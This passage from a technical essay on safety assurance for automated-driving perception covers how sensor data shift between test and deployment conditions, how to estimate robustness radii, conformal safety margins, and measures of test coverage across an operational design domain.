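P = Σ p(z) · P_z and Q = Σ q(z) · Q_z

The derivation uses an intermediate distribution that has the exposures of deployment but the sensor data of the tests:

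M = Σ q(z) · P_z

A fleet would meet M if the frequencies of the conditions changed and nothing else did. By the triangle inequality,

W(P, Q) ≤ W(P, M) + W(M, Q)

Only the exposures differ between P and M. Take the cheapest plan π for turning p into q, which in the wet autumn moves 0.4 of the probability from dry to 4 mm/h. For each pair of conditions z and z′ in the plan, move the cases of P_z onto those of P_z′ as cheaply as possible. Together these moves turn P into M, so

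W(P, M) ≤ Σ π(z, z′) · W(P_z, P_z′)

Assume that the sensor data change smoothly with the conditions, so that W(P_z, P_z′) ≤ L · d(z, z′) for every pair. The constant L is the most that sensor data can change per unit of change in the conditions. (The slope of the loss is a different constant, called G from here on.) The right-hand side is then at most L · Σ π(z, z′) · d(z, z′), which is L · W(p, q).

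M and Q have the same exposures, so no probability has to move between conditions. Moving P_z onto Q_z within each condition costs Σ q(z) · W(P_z, Q_z). Adding the two costs gives

W(P, Q) ≤ L · W(p, q) + Σ q(z) · W(P_z, Q_z)

The two terms correspond to between-condition shift and within-condition shift.

Both steps are standard in the theory of Markov chains, where a "kernel" assigns a distribution of next states to each current state, much as P_z assigns a distribution of images to each condition. Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, use them to separate the effect of a different starting distribution from the effect of a changed kernel. Qin and Hobert (2019), in *Geometric convergence bounds for Markov chains in Wasserstein distance*, derive both from a single lemma. They also settle whether, for a continuum of conditions, the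 optimal transport plans for all the pairs can be chosen so that averaging over them makes sense. L can't be made smaller in general, since *Propagation of Chaos for Nonlinear Markov Chains* (2026) shows that the smallest constant that works for all pairs of conditions is also the smallest that works for all pairs of distributions over conditions.

Suppose a LiDAR receives 100 points from a pedestrian in the dry and loses 5 points for every mm/h of rain. The wet autumn shifts the conditions by 1.6 mm/h, so the between-condition term is 5 × 1.6 = 8 points. If dirt on the sensor also removes 12 points in all weather, the within-condition term is 12 and the bound is 20, which here equals the exact distance. If the autumn had been as dry as the tests, the between-condition term would be zero, but the dirt would still remove 12 points.

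Declared limits and exposure caps bound only W(p, q) in the formula. L depends on the sensor and the physics of the scene. Q_z depends on what happens in deployment, so an operator could respect every limit, match the test exposures exactly and still have a large within-condition term. Declaring more parameters would help. For example, if the ODD included dirt on the sensor, dirtier sensors in the fleet would count as a between-condition shift. But Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties, because the possible combinations become practically infinite at the pixel level.

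### The same split for the Kullback–Leibler divergence

If each case carries a record of its condition, the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P is a product of two factors, one for the condition and one for the data given the condition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(q ‖ p) + Σ q(z) · KL(Q_z ‖ P_z)

Discarding the records of the conditions can only lower the left-hand side, so for sensor data alone the right-hand side is an upper bound.

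This version doesn't need L. If the images under each condition are unchanged, the wet autumn has a divergence of at most 0.51 whether the sensor produces one number or a million pixels. The disadvantage, as usual with this divergence, is that a single new kind of image, such as one taken through a scratched lens, makes the within-condition term infinite.

Thams and colleagues define their robustness sets so that the within-condition term is always zero, because the process that turns attributes into images cancels out of the ratio between the new distribution and the old. Their experiment on photographs used one image generator throughout, so it could not have revealed a within-condition shift. They acknowledge that the method "does not immediately extend" to changes in the images while the attributes stay fixed, and that a worst case may be too optimistic if it omits important real changes.

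### What one declared condition can contain

Images vary within every operating condition. This variation does no harm unless its proportions in operation differ from those in the tests, which makes it a distribution shift.

Rain rate has a unit and agreed thresholds, but it does not fully determine how rain affects sensor data. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small trial of pedestrian detection in December rain. The detection rate was 100% without rain, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain when an air-pressure system protected the camera. Under an ODD that specifies only the rain rate, the protected and unprotected cameras have the same operating conditions.

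Even in a test facility, the rain that reaches a sensor can differ from the equipment's setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, measured artificial rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area, with the equipment set to "drizzle". Average rates along six parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h, and only one path would satisfy the 7.6 mm/h limit in the motorway specification. The artificial rain also contained many small, slow drops that were absent from natural rain at the same rate.

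Drop size affects how rain scatters light. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number of LiDAR points on a target fell as the rain rate rose, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters thought the number recovered because changes in the nozzles had changed the drops. Xia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the returning signal weakened in heavier rain but the number of points hardly changed.

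Public datasets describe rain even more coarsely. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and counts a scene as rainy if its text description contains the word "rain". This label doesn't give the rain's intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. Some "clear" scenes may also have roads still wet from earlier rain. An error rate for "rain, day" from such data therefore averages over an unknown mix of rain intensities and road conditions.

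An unrecorded factor can reverse the expected trend. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that LiDAR detection improved as snowfall became heavier in two datasets. The falling snow added noise, but the vehicles in heavier snow returned more points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow settling on the vehicles enlarged their surfaces and made them scatter light more evenly. If that is right, a test in heavy snow would be a poor guide to a deployment where snow is falling but hasn't settled on the vehicles.

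Illuminance has a similar gap. Two cars that pass each other on a motorway at sunset may be in the same declared condition, although only one is driving into the sun. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) addresses this problem for an automated truck-docking system specified for daytime use with a fixed camera. Glare depended on the sun's height and direction relative to the camera, so the ODD had to include the sun's position. The simulator could not reproduce the glare reliably, so the study used a scale-model truck with real hardware. After dark, glare comes from other sources. In simulations reported in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), reflections of street lamps substantially impaired the detection of lane markings.

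Clothing also matters under headlights. Automotive Dive reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic braking in three 2023 models and found that reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes can hinder some systems. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The same change in the images therefore helped one system and stopped another from detecting the pedestrian, at the same level of light. Overall, braking systems improved from avoiding no night-time impacts in AAA's 2019 tests to avoiding 60% in 2025, but that average doesn't apply to a road crew in reflective jackets.

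### Where the sensor data jump

Fog has a simple optical model, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use to add fog to simulated camera images. The contrast of an object at distance s falls by a factor of exp(−αs), where α measures the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so α equals ln 20 divided by the visibility. For an object 50 metres away, this gives:

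| Visibility | Contrast remaining at 50 m |
|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 93% |
| 1,000 m | 86% |
| 165 m | 40% |
| 100 m | 22% |
| 50 m | 5% |

The curve is smooth, but its slope varies widely. Each metre of lost visibility reduces contrast about 50 times as much between 100 and 50 metres as between 2,000 and 1,000 metres. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope, so it greatly overstates the effect of light mist. On a logarithmic scale of visibility, the steepest part of this range is only about five times as steep as the gentlest.

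LiDAR data change less smoothly in fog. In the model that Panwar and colleagues use, the laser return from an object weakens with distance until the light scattered back by the fog is stronger. The sensor then records a nearby point in the fog instead of the object. Real sensors have a similar cut-off when they reduce the returning light to a few peaks. In *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that keeps the full signal from scans in artificial fog, conventional peak detection discarded most returns from objects when the fog was dense.

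These jumps don't necessarily make L infinite, because L compares distributions, not single returns. Objects at different distances disappear at different fog densities, so the share of lost returns can grow gradually. A jump in the whole distribution requires a change that affects every case at once. For example, if a car turns on its headlights at exactly 1,000 lux, the images at 999 and 1,001 lux differ sharply and no finite L covers the step. The developer could fix this by declaring headlight state as a separate parameter.

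Even without a jump, the response to a changing condition can reverse direction. *PaniCar* (2025) reports tests of four detectors on footage of a car with flashing emergency lights, filmed from 3 to 30 metres away. Average confidence was highest at 10 metres, so a test at that distance alone would have given the most favourable result. At shorter distances the lights saturated the image, and at longer distances they hid the car.

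### Measuring L

To measure L, testers need the same scenes under several known conditions. Real weather doesn't provide them, because fog comes with changes in light and traffic, and testers can't choose its density. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) also reports that real datasets typically lack visibility labels, and for that reason it added synthetic fog to clear recordings.

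FogDrive contains 666 simulated scenes, each in a clear version and at three fog densities. Matching each clear frame with its foggy copy is a transport plan, so the average distance between the copies is an upper bound on W(P_z, P_z′). This average is easy to estimate even when the images have a million pixels. But the bound holds only for the simulator's fog, and four levels of visibility can miss a range between them where the data change faster. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged in the foggy versions because fog droplets are far smaller than the radar's wavelength of about 4 mm. This is physically sensible, but it makes L for radar in fog zero by assumption.

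Test facilities use real sensors, but errors in the nominal conditions cause errors in L. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at one German facility where nominal rainfall rates of 10 and 50 mm/h were actually about 8.7 and 31.2 mm/h. An analyst who used the nominal figures would divide the change in the data by 40 mm/h instead of 22.5, and so underestimate the average rate of change by 44%.

Measurement is easier if a single score replaces the image. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle between two moving obstacles and compared distributions of its prediction errors. They used the obstacles' average sideways speed as the observed condition. The Wasserstein distance between generated and actual errors was smallest when the generator used the correct speed and grew as the speed moved away from it. This supports the smoothness assumption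 for one score in one simulator. Rahaman and colleagues note that the factor driving the change may not be observable, in which case the measured parameter is only a proxy for it.

### Pixel distance and detection error

A bound on the distance between images is useful only if that distance tracks the detector's errors, and the common pixel measures do this poorly. Two standard scores are PSNR, which is based on squared pixel differences, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that cropping a few pixels from the edge of an image sharply lowers both scores, although the content is unaffected. In FogDrive, both scores poorly predicted how much a fog-removal program would help a detector. *Beyond Aesthetics* (2026) found a similar mismatch in murky underwater scenes, where most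 quality measures showed a loss of quality before the model's performance had changed much.

Contrast can also mislead by rising when part of the scene is obscured. When *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) exposed a driver-assistance camera to a pulsed light near a pedestrian, the measured contrast between the pedestrian and the background more than quadrupled, while glare and a dark band obscured part of the road. The detector's confidence is not a safe substitute either. In *GSRAIN* (2026), one detector misclassified a nearby truck as a car in synthetic rain, and its confidence in that label increased as the rain grew heavier.

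The evidence for smoothness is better within a single type of disturbance. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with severity for most synthetic corruptions. Corruptions that disrupt the structure of objects generally reduced accuracy more than ordinary losses of image quality. One could therefore measure how quickly accuracy falls with severity for each type of disturbance, but a single pixel distance for all of them would be unreliable.

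Image distance is not needed to bound the effect of between-condition shift. If a smooth penalty changes by at most G per unit of image distance, the bound on the increase in average penalty is G times the whole two-part bound, and its between-condition part is G · L · W(p, q). But G · L is at least as large as the steepest slope of the penalty across conditions, which testers can estimate from their results under each condition, so using image distance can only loosen this part of the bound. Combining the cells' error rates with the exposure caps, and adding a separate allowance for within-condition shift, gives a tighter bound.

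In the four-cell example, suppose that 1% of rainy-night inputs in deployment contain an unrecorded condition that was absent from the tests and always makes the detector fail. The error rate on rainy nights rises from 2.0% to

0.99 × 2.0% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.98%

When rainy nights are at their cap of 15%, the bound on the average error rises by 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.147 percentage points, from 0.605% to about 0.75%. This increase of nearly a quarter comes from 0.15% of all encounters. The total variation radius grows only from 0.40 to at most 0.4015, while the Kullback–Leibler radius becomes infinite. If the unrecorded condition affects 5% of rainy-night inputs instead of 1%, the bound is 1.34%, even though the declared limits and exposure caps are unchanged.

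## Estimating the radius from data gathered under different conditions

The last version of the four-cell example allowed for 1% of rainy-night inputs containing something absent from the tests. That 1% was invented. A developer has to estimate the real figure, or a radius large enough to allow for it, and before deployment the main evidence is data gathered under other conditions.

The usual finite-sample radius does not use such evidence, because it allows only for sampling error. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures*, Liu, Amini and colleagues (2023) designed a controller that stops a fault in one part of a system, such as two vehicles in a convoy getting too close, from causing faults elsewhere. They recorded test runs, subtracted the behaviour that a linear model predicts, treated the remainder as samples of an unknown disturbance, and set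 the radius with a version of the usual formula. The test runs had no faults or control delay, but the controller acts after a fault and with a delay, so the method assumes that the disturbance has the same distribution in both situations.

Other methods need the radius as an input. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, predict during flight whether a swarm of drones will meet its specification. Their guarantee assumes a known upper bound on the divergence between the trajectories used in design and the real ones. They discuss ways to estimate this bound but acknowledge that in practice it is often unknown in advance and acts as a tuning parameter.

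### Holding out conditions

Testers can measure the effect of a changed condition directly. They collect data under several conditions, set aside the data from one, and calculate its distance from the rest. After repeating this for each condition, they can set the radius to a high value among the distances, such as the largest.

Suppose a perception system estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and every error is 0.10 m larger in rain of 2 mm/h than in dry weather, 0.25 m larger at 4 mm/h and 0.50 m larger at 6 mm/h. Testers hold out each rain rate in turn and compare its errors with those from the next lighter condition, finding Wasserstein distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 m. They take the largest, 0.25 m, as their estimate of the radius r for rain 2 mm/h heavier than in the data they kept.

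The motorway specification permits rain up to 7.6 mm/h. If errors at that rate are 0.85 m larger than in the dry, the distance from the heaviest tested rain is 0.35 m, and a radius of 0.25 m is too small. The ODD shows which conditions the estimate has to cover, though it doesn't contain the 0.35 m figure. Testers therefore know they need data at 7.6 mm/h and can ignore rain at 20 mm/h.

This approach has two advantages over building the radius from declared limits. It uses a single score for each case, such as an error in metres, so testers avoid the very large samples that a distance between images would require. The measured distance also includes both terms of the two-part bound, because data from another night differ in dirt, traffic and street lighting as well as rain rate. However, it includes only the within-condition shifts that happened to occur during data collection.

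### Turning a radius into a safety margin

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated success rate. Suppose a tracker has made 99 predictions of another vehicle's position, and a developer ranks the errors by size. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 past errors. If that error is 0.60 m, a circle of radius 0.60 m around the next prediction has at least a 90% chance of containing the vehicle. The argument works for any tracker and any distribution of errors, but it fails if the new error comes from a different distribution.

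Robust conformal prediction enlarges the margin so that the success rate holds for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a set with two parameters, ε and ρ. A distribution belongs to the set if one can reach it from the test distribution by moving at most a share ρ of the probability farther than ε. They call the small movements local shift and the unlimited ones global shift. For a target success rate of 1 − α, the margin is

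margin = (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the past errors + ε

apart from a small correction for the number of past errors. In the worst case, every error grows by ε and a share ρ of the cases jumps from inside the margin to outside it. With a 90% target, ρ = 0.03 and ε = 0.25 m, the developer takes the 93rd percentile of the past errors and adds 0.25 m.

ρ is a total variation radius when ε is zero, and ε is an ∞-Wasserstein radius when ρ is zero. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the farthest that any probability has to move under the best transport plan. Local and global shifts differ in how far cases move, whereas the two-part bound separates shifts by their cause. Light dirt that adds a few centimetres to every error is a local shift. A scratch that ruins 1% of the images is a global shift, and so is an increase in rainy nights if errors are much larger on those nights.

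No finite margin exists when ρ is at least α, because the displaced cases alone could account for every miss the target allows. The exposure caps in the four-cell example gave a total variation radius of 0.40, so no finite margin would meet a 90% target, for which α is 0.10.

Aolaritei and colleagues first tested the method on shifts of known size by adding noise to the pixels of standard image collections and changing up to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target as the changes grew, while the robust version stayed above it. They set ρ to the share of changed labels. In theory, ε is the size of the pixel noise times the steepest slope of the score. This was too loose in practice, so they replaced the slope with a constant of 2, which worked throughout.

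Aolaritei and colleagues also used photographs from wildlife cameras, with a test set from camera locations absent from the training data. Here the method outputs a list of possible species instead of a distance. Lists that included the right answer 90% of the time contained about 7 of the 182 classes. The researchers found suitable values of ε and ρ by trying a range on the photographs from the new locations. This shows that the set can describe a real shift, but a developer would have to choose both values before seeing the new data. The researchers leave estimating ε and ρ automatically to future work.

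### Adjusting the margin to the observed condition

The radius can be smaller if the margin changes with the conditions. Rahaman and colleagues built a planner of this kind for their simulated vehicle and its two moving obstacles. They assume that an observable parameter, in this case the obstacles' average sideways speed, indicates which distribution the vehicle is facing. The planner works in four steps:

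1. It measures the sideways speed over a short initial period.
2. A conditional diffusion model generates prediction errors for that speed. Such a model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, given a description of the condition.
3. The planner divides each generated error by a typical size for its time step, look-ahead and obstacle, then keeps only the largest result from each run. A bound on this single score limits all the errors in a run at once.
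4. It takes the conformal quantile of these scores, adds a correction for r, and plans a path that avoids the enlarged regions around the predicted positions.

Here r is the distance between the generated scores and the real ones under the current condition. Matching the generator to the condition should remove most of the shift between conditions, leaving the generator's own inaccuracy and any shift within the condition. Rahaman and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α if r is large enough and the planner can always find a permissible path. They acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge of the deployment, and offer two ways to estimate it.

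One way to estimate the radius is to record a few runs under the deployment condition and measure the distance between their scores and the generated ones. The experiments used the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the largest gap between scores at the same position in the two sorted lists, so it can depend on a single extreme case that a small sample may miss.

The other is an analytical bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the squares of the movements and then takes the root:

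W₂ ≤ Σⱼ vⱼ · M(j) · √H(j)

The sum runs over the steps in which the diffusion model removes noise. The term vⱼ is the amount of noise at step j, H(j) is the network's mean squared error at that step after rescaling, and M(j) limits how much the error can grow. Rahaman and colleagues estimate H(j) from a small validation set that also comes from the deployment condition. M(j) depends partly on the network's steepest slope. They estimate this as the largest slope between randomly chosen pairs of inputs, so the estimate may be too low.

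A bound on W₂ doesn't in general limit the ∞-Wasserstein distance, because a few cases can move a long way without changing the average much. But by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (W₂/ε)² of cases move farther than ε, and this fraction could serve as the ρ of a Lévy–Prokhorov set.

Both methods need data from the deployment condition. If there are none, Rahaman and colleagues estimate r from the pooled validation data of the nearest conditions they have seen. This assumes that the generator is about as accurate at the new condition as at its neighbours.

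The planner was tested in ten simulated environments. Both obstacles keep to their lanes in the original calibration data, but in the test environments they drift towards the centre line and, in most cases, cross it. The generator was trained only on the five even-numbered environments. The target success rate was 90%.

| Case | Calibration errors | Correction for r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | From one fixed condition | None |
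| 1 | Generated for the observed speed | None |
| 2 | Generated for the observed speed | Measured from test data |
| 3 | Generated for the observed speed | From the analytical bound |

When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, Case 0 led to frequent safety violations and Case 1 led to some. Cases 2 and 3 led to almost none, and their regions met the 90% target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the regions missed the obstacles too often. A low collision count is therefore weak evidence that r is right. The share of runs in which the regions contained the obstacles is a better test.

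The comparison between Case 1 and the two robust cases shows that a generator matched to the current condition can still need a correction. But this was a small simulation with one varying parameter and no camera images or weather. The interpolation was also easy, because the obstacles' targets moved by only 0.03 units from one environment to the next, in a corridor whose lanes were one unit apart. Four of the unseen environments lay between two that the generator had seen, and the fifth was just beyond the end of the range. Rahaman and colleagues do not make clear whether r in the unseen environments came from interpolation or from data recorded there. They leave shifts caused by other road users' reactions to the vehicle for future work.

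### When the estimated radius is too small

Guo proves a general result that if a model estimates the radius from data, and the estimate is smaller than the true distance with probability u, the robust guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − u. The reliability a developer can claim is therefore limited by the probability that the radius covers the true distance, however sophisticated the model.

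The guarantee can also hold when the radius is too small, because the real distribution may be far less harmful than the worst one at the same distance. In Guo's simulated investment portfolios, one method's radius was smaller than an approximate measure of the distance in all 4,000 trials, but the method's bound on cost still held every time. A smaller radius may be enough for a particular task, but a developer would need separate evidence about that task to justify using one.

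Guo also tested calibrated radii under unfamiliar conditions. One method used a neural network to predict the distribution from the current condition, much as Rahaman and colleagues use a diffusion model. The comparison method used the observed sample and ignored the condition. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated tasks in which the radius covered the approximate distance. The target was 95%.

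| New tasks | Network | Network with safety margin | Observed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between training conditions | 94.7% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| In an unseen low range | 91.0% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| In an unseen high range | 76.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Model deliberately wrong | 19.4% | 33.2% | 68.9% |

The network nearly met the target when it interpolated and missed it badly in the unseen high range. This gives developers a reason to test right up to the declared limits, so that every permitted deployment lies between tested conditions. Even then, the network's radius was reliable only if the assumptions it relied on about the data were roughly correct, and the safety margin helped little when they were wrong.

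Generated data also add their own error. In a separate experiment with a 95% coverage target, Guo held the radius fixed and varied the number of scenarios drawn from a fitted model. The radius covered the true distance in 87.5% of tasks with as many scenarios as original data points, and in 94.2% with ten times as many.

An operator can instead correct the radius as deployment data arrive. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed calibration covered the distance 59.3% of the time and never recovered. An adaptive rule that widened the radius after failures covered it 94.9% of the time, but took 123 observations to recover. Rahaman and colleagues avoid adaptive rules because the rules' guarantees hold on average over time and don't ensure safety at each moment.

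### Predicting unobserved shift from observed shift

Before entering a new city, an operator may know how the declared parameters will change but have no sensor data from there. The operator could still estimate r if the size of the observed shift predicted the size of the unobserved one. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined whether it does, using 680 social-science studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, after adjusting for differences in characteristics such as age, gender and education.

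Even after the adjustment, intervals that should have contained the other site's result 95% of the time did so less often, and sometimes did worse than unadjusted intervals. However, when Jin and colleagues put both shifts on a standard scale, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the observed one. They measured the observed shift as the difference in each characteristic's average, divided by its standard deviation and combined across characteristics. The unexplained shift was the difference in the result that remained after the adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the part of the result that the characteristics do not explain. Intervals based on the assumption that the unexplained shift was no larger than the observed one met the 95% target in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

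Jin and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which many small, independent accidents make different kinds of participant more or less likely. Because the accidents are not biased in any direction, they disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree, so the change in the recorded ones is a measure of the disturbance's strength. Without the standard scale, the pattern disappeared or the intervals became much wider.

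In an ODD, the recorded characteristics correspond to the declared parameters, and the unexplained shift corresponds to the shift within a given set of conditions. The model might suit a fleet that moves between similar districts of one city, where many small differences add up. It is much less suitable for a planned launch in a new climate. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to sites that try to copy one another. As a counterexample, they give a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people.

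The rule also fails when a sensor gets dirty and the declared parameters stay the same. The observed shift is then zero, so the rule predicts no unobserved shift. A developer could check the rule on existing test sites before relying on it. Ten sites would give 45 pairs, but the pairs share sites, so the evidence would be closer to ten observations than to 45.

### How many conditions an estimate needs

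Guo's calibration method gives a minimum number of conditions. Suppose testers have measured the distance from their main test data to each of T other conditions, and the deployment condition comes from the same source as those T. Its distance is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so it exceeds all the measured distances with probability at most 1/(T + 1). To have confidence 1 − β that the largest measured distance is a sufficient radius, the testers need

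T ≥ 1/β − 1

| Confidence that r is large enough | Conditions needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

With fewer conditions, the method returns an infinite radius. Even if Rahaman and colleagues' environments were random draws, the five in the training set would support at most 83% confidence, and all ten at most 91%. Their generator can produce a thousand errors for any sideways speed, but those errors would all come from the same condition.

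The chance that the radius is too small adds to the chance that the conformal margin fails. A developer who wants 90% overall could allow 5% for each, which requires 19 conditions. Guo accounts separately for error in the measured distances. If a measured distance is too low with probability γ, the confidence falls to 1 − β − γ. Collecting more cases under each condition can reduce γ but not β, so a thousand recordings from the same rainy night still count as one condition.

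The requirement that test and deployment conditions come from the same source is hard to meet because companies choose where to test and where to launch. A developer could draw test conditions at random from a model of exposure within the ODD, such as Wiesbrock's, but the resulting confidence is an average over conditions. In Guo's simulations of stock ordering, radii meant to cover the distance in 95% of tasks did so in 95.5% overall, but the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. If rainy nights make up 5% of the conditions, a radius with 95% confidence could be too small on all of them.

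To find a radius that covers each condition, a developer can assume that the data change smoothly and test at regular intervals. In the earlier LiDAR example, each mm/h of rain removed 5 points from a pedestrian. Five evenly spaced tests from 0 to 7.6 mm/h put every permitted rain rate within 0.95 mm/h of a tested one, so the remaining between-condition radius is 4.75 points. Testing five values of each of six parameters takes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Developers can feasibly test such a grid for only a few parameters, and the resulting radius covers changes in the other parameters only as far as they happened to vary during the tests.

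## Showing that tests cover the domain

A grid of 15,625 test points covers only six parameters, and a developer is unlikely to complete it if every point requires footage of real rain or fog. Most test programmes reach only part of the domain. Coverage is the share they have reached, and the same tests can have 100% coverage by one measure and almost none by another.

### Counting cells and combinations

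The usual approach is to divide the domain into cells and count those that contain a test. Three ranges of rain rate, three of light and four of speed make 36 cells, and adding another parameter with three values makes 108. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of 20 conditions with three values each, which produce 3,486,784,401 cells. Testing each cell once, at one test per second, would take 110 years.

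Some cells describe situations that cannot occur. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* removes them with logical rules, such as one that excludes cars crossing a motorway. But even rules that removed 99% of the cells in the example would leave about 35 million.

Cheng and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, k-projection coverage. The tests must include every combination of values for any k conditions, whatever the other conditions are. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so full pair coverage requires 1,710 combinations. Full coverage of triples requires 30,780. (The paper prints 10,260, but its formula gives the higher number.) Each image covers one combination for every pair, so the tests may need far fewer than 1,710 images. Experts can also give important values a higher weight. If rain and night each have a weight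 of 3, the tests need nine images of rainy nights.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a detector for cars ahead, with six conditions: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. These conditions have 72 possible combinations. Starting from five images, their tool selected six more combinations and generated an image of each with a simulator. Together, the 11 images covered every possible pair of values from any two conditions.

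However, 11 images can occupy at most 11 of the 72 cells. Weather, curvature and oncoming traffic alone have 12 combinations, so at least one of those was missing. A detector that fails only on wet curves with oncoming headlights could pass a test set with full pair coverage. Pair coverage is good at exposing failures that one or two conditions cause, but it doesn't bound the worst-condition error.

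### Measuring the space around the tests

Geometric measures treat each test as a point in parameter space, so nobody has to choose cell boundaries. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such measures that Hirschle and colleagues evaluated for aviation.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the tests. Suppose the permitted rain rate runs from 0 to 7.6 mm/h and the testers drove at 0, 1 and 7.6 mm/h. The hull spans the whole range, so coverage is 100%, even though no tests were run between 1 and 7.6 mm/h. Further tests in the gap would not change the score. The hull also becomes hard to compute when there are many parameters.

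A second measure draws a sphere around each test and adds up the space inside the spheres. With a radius of 0.5 mm/h, the total for the three tests is 39% of the range. With a radius of 2 mm/h, the total is 118% because the outer spheres extend beyond the domain, yet rain rates between 3 and 5.6 mm/h are outside every sphere.

Hirschle and colleagues recommend kernel density estimation, which replaces each test with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. Low totals show which regions are thinly tested, and the method works better with many parameters. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps, and wide bumps can hide a narrow gap.

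### Coverage of recorded traffic

Many developers take their test scenarios from recorded driving. They need to know whether the extracted scenarios cover everything relevant in the ODD, and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) call these type I and type II coverage.

To measure type I coverage, they sort scenarios into categories, such as a car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

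coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over all tags and categories. The score is 100% when every tag occurs at least n times in every category, and a surplus in one category cannot make up for a shortage in another. Type II coverage is the share of recorded moments, or of nearby vehicles, that belong to at least one scenario.

De Gelder and colleagues applied both measures to HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They used ten categories and 18 tags. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so type I coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags described only the surrounding vehicles, their positions and their movements, so the score did not measure coverage of other conditions, such as rain.

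For type II, the scenarios covered about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very broad categories, such as "driving on motorway", and software that detects scenarios that did not happen can also produce a perfect score. Finer categories retain more information, but each one needs its own examples of every tag, which makes high type I coverage harder to reach.

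They leave open how large n should be. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) score each scene by multiplying its coverage in the training data by one minus its complexity, so a complex scene needs more examples to reach the same score. They report that the score correlates with the performance of a trained route-planning model. This supports varying n by scene, but a correlation does not give an error rate for any scene.

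### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues worked through the whole process for VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the same five numbers that define the operating condition. A camera-based detector is much harder to cover, because each cell of its operating domain contains an unlimited variety of images.

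| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 options | 9 | 1 |

Their method has five steps. Grouping merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, but they had only five inputs and did not need it. Dependency analysis then sorts relationships into those that follow from physics and those that engineers can only estimate from data. Engineers can use physics to prove that a cell is impossible or harmless, but a statistical model can only show that it is unlikely.

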